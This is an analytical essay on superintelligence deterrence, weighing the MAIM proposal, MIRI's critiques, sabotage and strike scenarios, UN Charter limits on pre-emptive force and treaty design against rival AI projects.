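To act in time, a government has to know what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two ways a government could misjudge this. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a threat, and attack. Or they might watch the large data centres and miss a better algorithm, as many of them did before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Spying could make matters worse, since an agent who can monitor a rival's project can probably steal from it too.

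Hendrycks proposed a red line at the point where a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help, which he calls an intelligence recursion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers approach this line gradually, as their systems take over one research task after another. A rival might never find a clear moment to act, or might find it only when very little time is left.

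Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can work without being precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took weeks, governments could agree on an earlier line and use inspections to check it.

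That answer depends on a rival accepting inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could persuade it to accept them, but MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could threaten something else, such as the rival's economy, but that would be ordinary coercion. MIRI prefers red lines at chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see than research.

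Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the few tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

Even a large strike might not delay a country's AI project for long. Suppose it destroyed 90 per cent of the country's chips and none could be replaced. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, better algorithms would make up the loss in about two years. If the project had been using only a fifth of the country's chips and the government gave it all the survivors, it would have half as many as before and recover in about eight months. A coalition that controlled new chips and restricted research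 could make the delay last longer, which is one reason to want a treaty in addition to the threat of a strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries to leave their projects partly vulnerable. Few governments would willingly do that, and companies have their own reasons to guard against theft.

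Hendrycks and colleagues last revised their paper in April 2025, and Washington has not clearly adopted the idea. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. It recommends threatening sanctions and other penalties against anyone who steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure. This policy would punish sabotage that, under MAIM, the United States would be expected to tolerate from its rivals.

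Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with MIRI less than it first appears. They want deterrence to develop into agreements with inspections, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI regard the threat of force as central to their proposed agreement. If governments could reliably detect and disrupt a recursion, they might manage for some time without a treaty. But that looks hard, so the case is stronger for a treaty with limits that inspectors can check much earlier.

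### Does the UN Charter allow a pre-emptive strike?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also respond to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a government facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

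Scher and colleagues argue in their draft that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone and could arrive very quickly. They cite Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments will use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

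Members of an AI treaty could try to agree in advance to strikes on their own territory. Lawyers disagree about how much such consent could authorise, particularly if the government withdrew it before the attack. A clause giving this consent would have no legal effect on an outsider, which has not consented to the treaty. If a strike on an outsider was unlawful, the outsider could claim self-defence when it hit back.

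Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such threats self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance upsets the balance. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger, and compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but the first government to strike would have to justify itself under the existing ones. That would be much easier if many countries had already agreed that building superintelligence threatened them all.

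### When the judges are also the strongest members

The United States and China would be the Executive Council's only initial members, so they would decide whether a state had violated the agreement and whether an attack was justified. If a ruling requires both to agree, neither is likely to be found in breach. A smaller country could lose its AI chips under a ruling by two governments that would be unlikely to face the same penalty.

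Either founder could also misuse the clause to attack an economic rival. The attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews it only afterwards. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. False or exaggerated claims about AI could be even harder to disprove, because the same chips can train a dangerous system or run a harmless service.

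Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects who already holds power over AI and can admit other members later. They also think states would take protective action whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Written conditions at least let other governments hold an attacker to a standard, and members can complain about misuse under Article XI. This is a reasonable defence of the limits in Article XII, but not of giving the attacker a vote on its own conduct. Drafters could ask independent experts to publish an assessment of the evidence soon after an attack, or beforehand if there was time.

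### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. The hardest AI cases would involve the United States or China, which have both nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI developers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

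Limited attacks on nuclear powers do happen. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles have also hit Amazon data centres and put some American military systems out of action. But we can't tell from either case how China would react if American missiles destroyed a project it considered essential to its survival.

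In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers what a country might do if its rival were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar, Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists missiles and bombs as the last option and the most likely to cause escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise favour small, covert attacks first, so that a rival has time to back down.

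Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its country, and that a missile strike would halve this risk. The strike would be worthwhile only if it carried less than about a 5 per cent chance of an equally destructive nuclear war. A government that feared certain extinction would accept much more risk, while one that thought the danger speculative would accept almost none. A threat to strike is therefore believable only if the rival knows how seriously the government takes superintelligence. Fear could also lead to an attack that nobody had planned. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that rivals may be tempted to start a preventive conflict if they expect the United States to gain powerful AI well before they do.

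Governments would need such threats less if some breaches were technically harder to commit. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. An agent working for a customs service might refuse to approve a forbidden chip shipment, and one in a military command might refuse to help plan an attack that exceeded the agreed limits. Rivals would need a way to verify that the agents worked this way, and states would have to settle how the agents should interpret vague terms and who was responsible for their mistakes. The idea suits rules about how states use AI better than a ban on training it. A government that wanted to cheat could give the job to people or to a different agent, so inspectors would still have to check for either.
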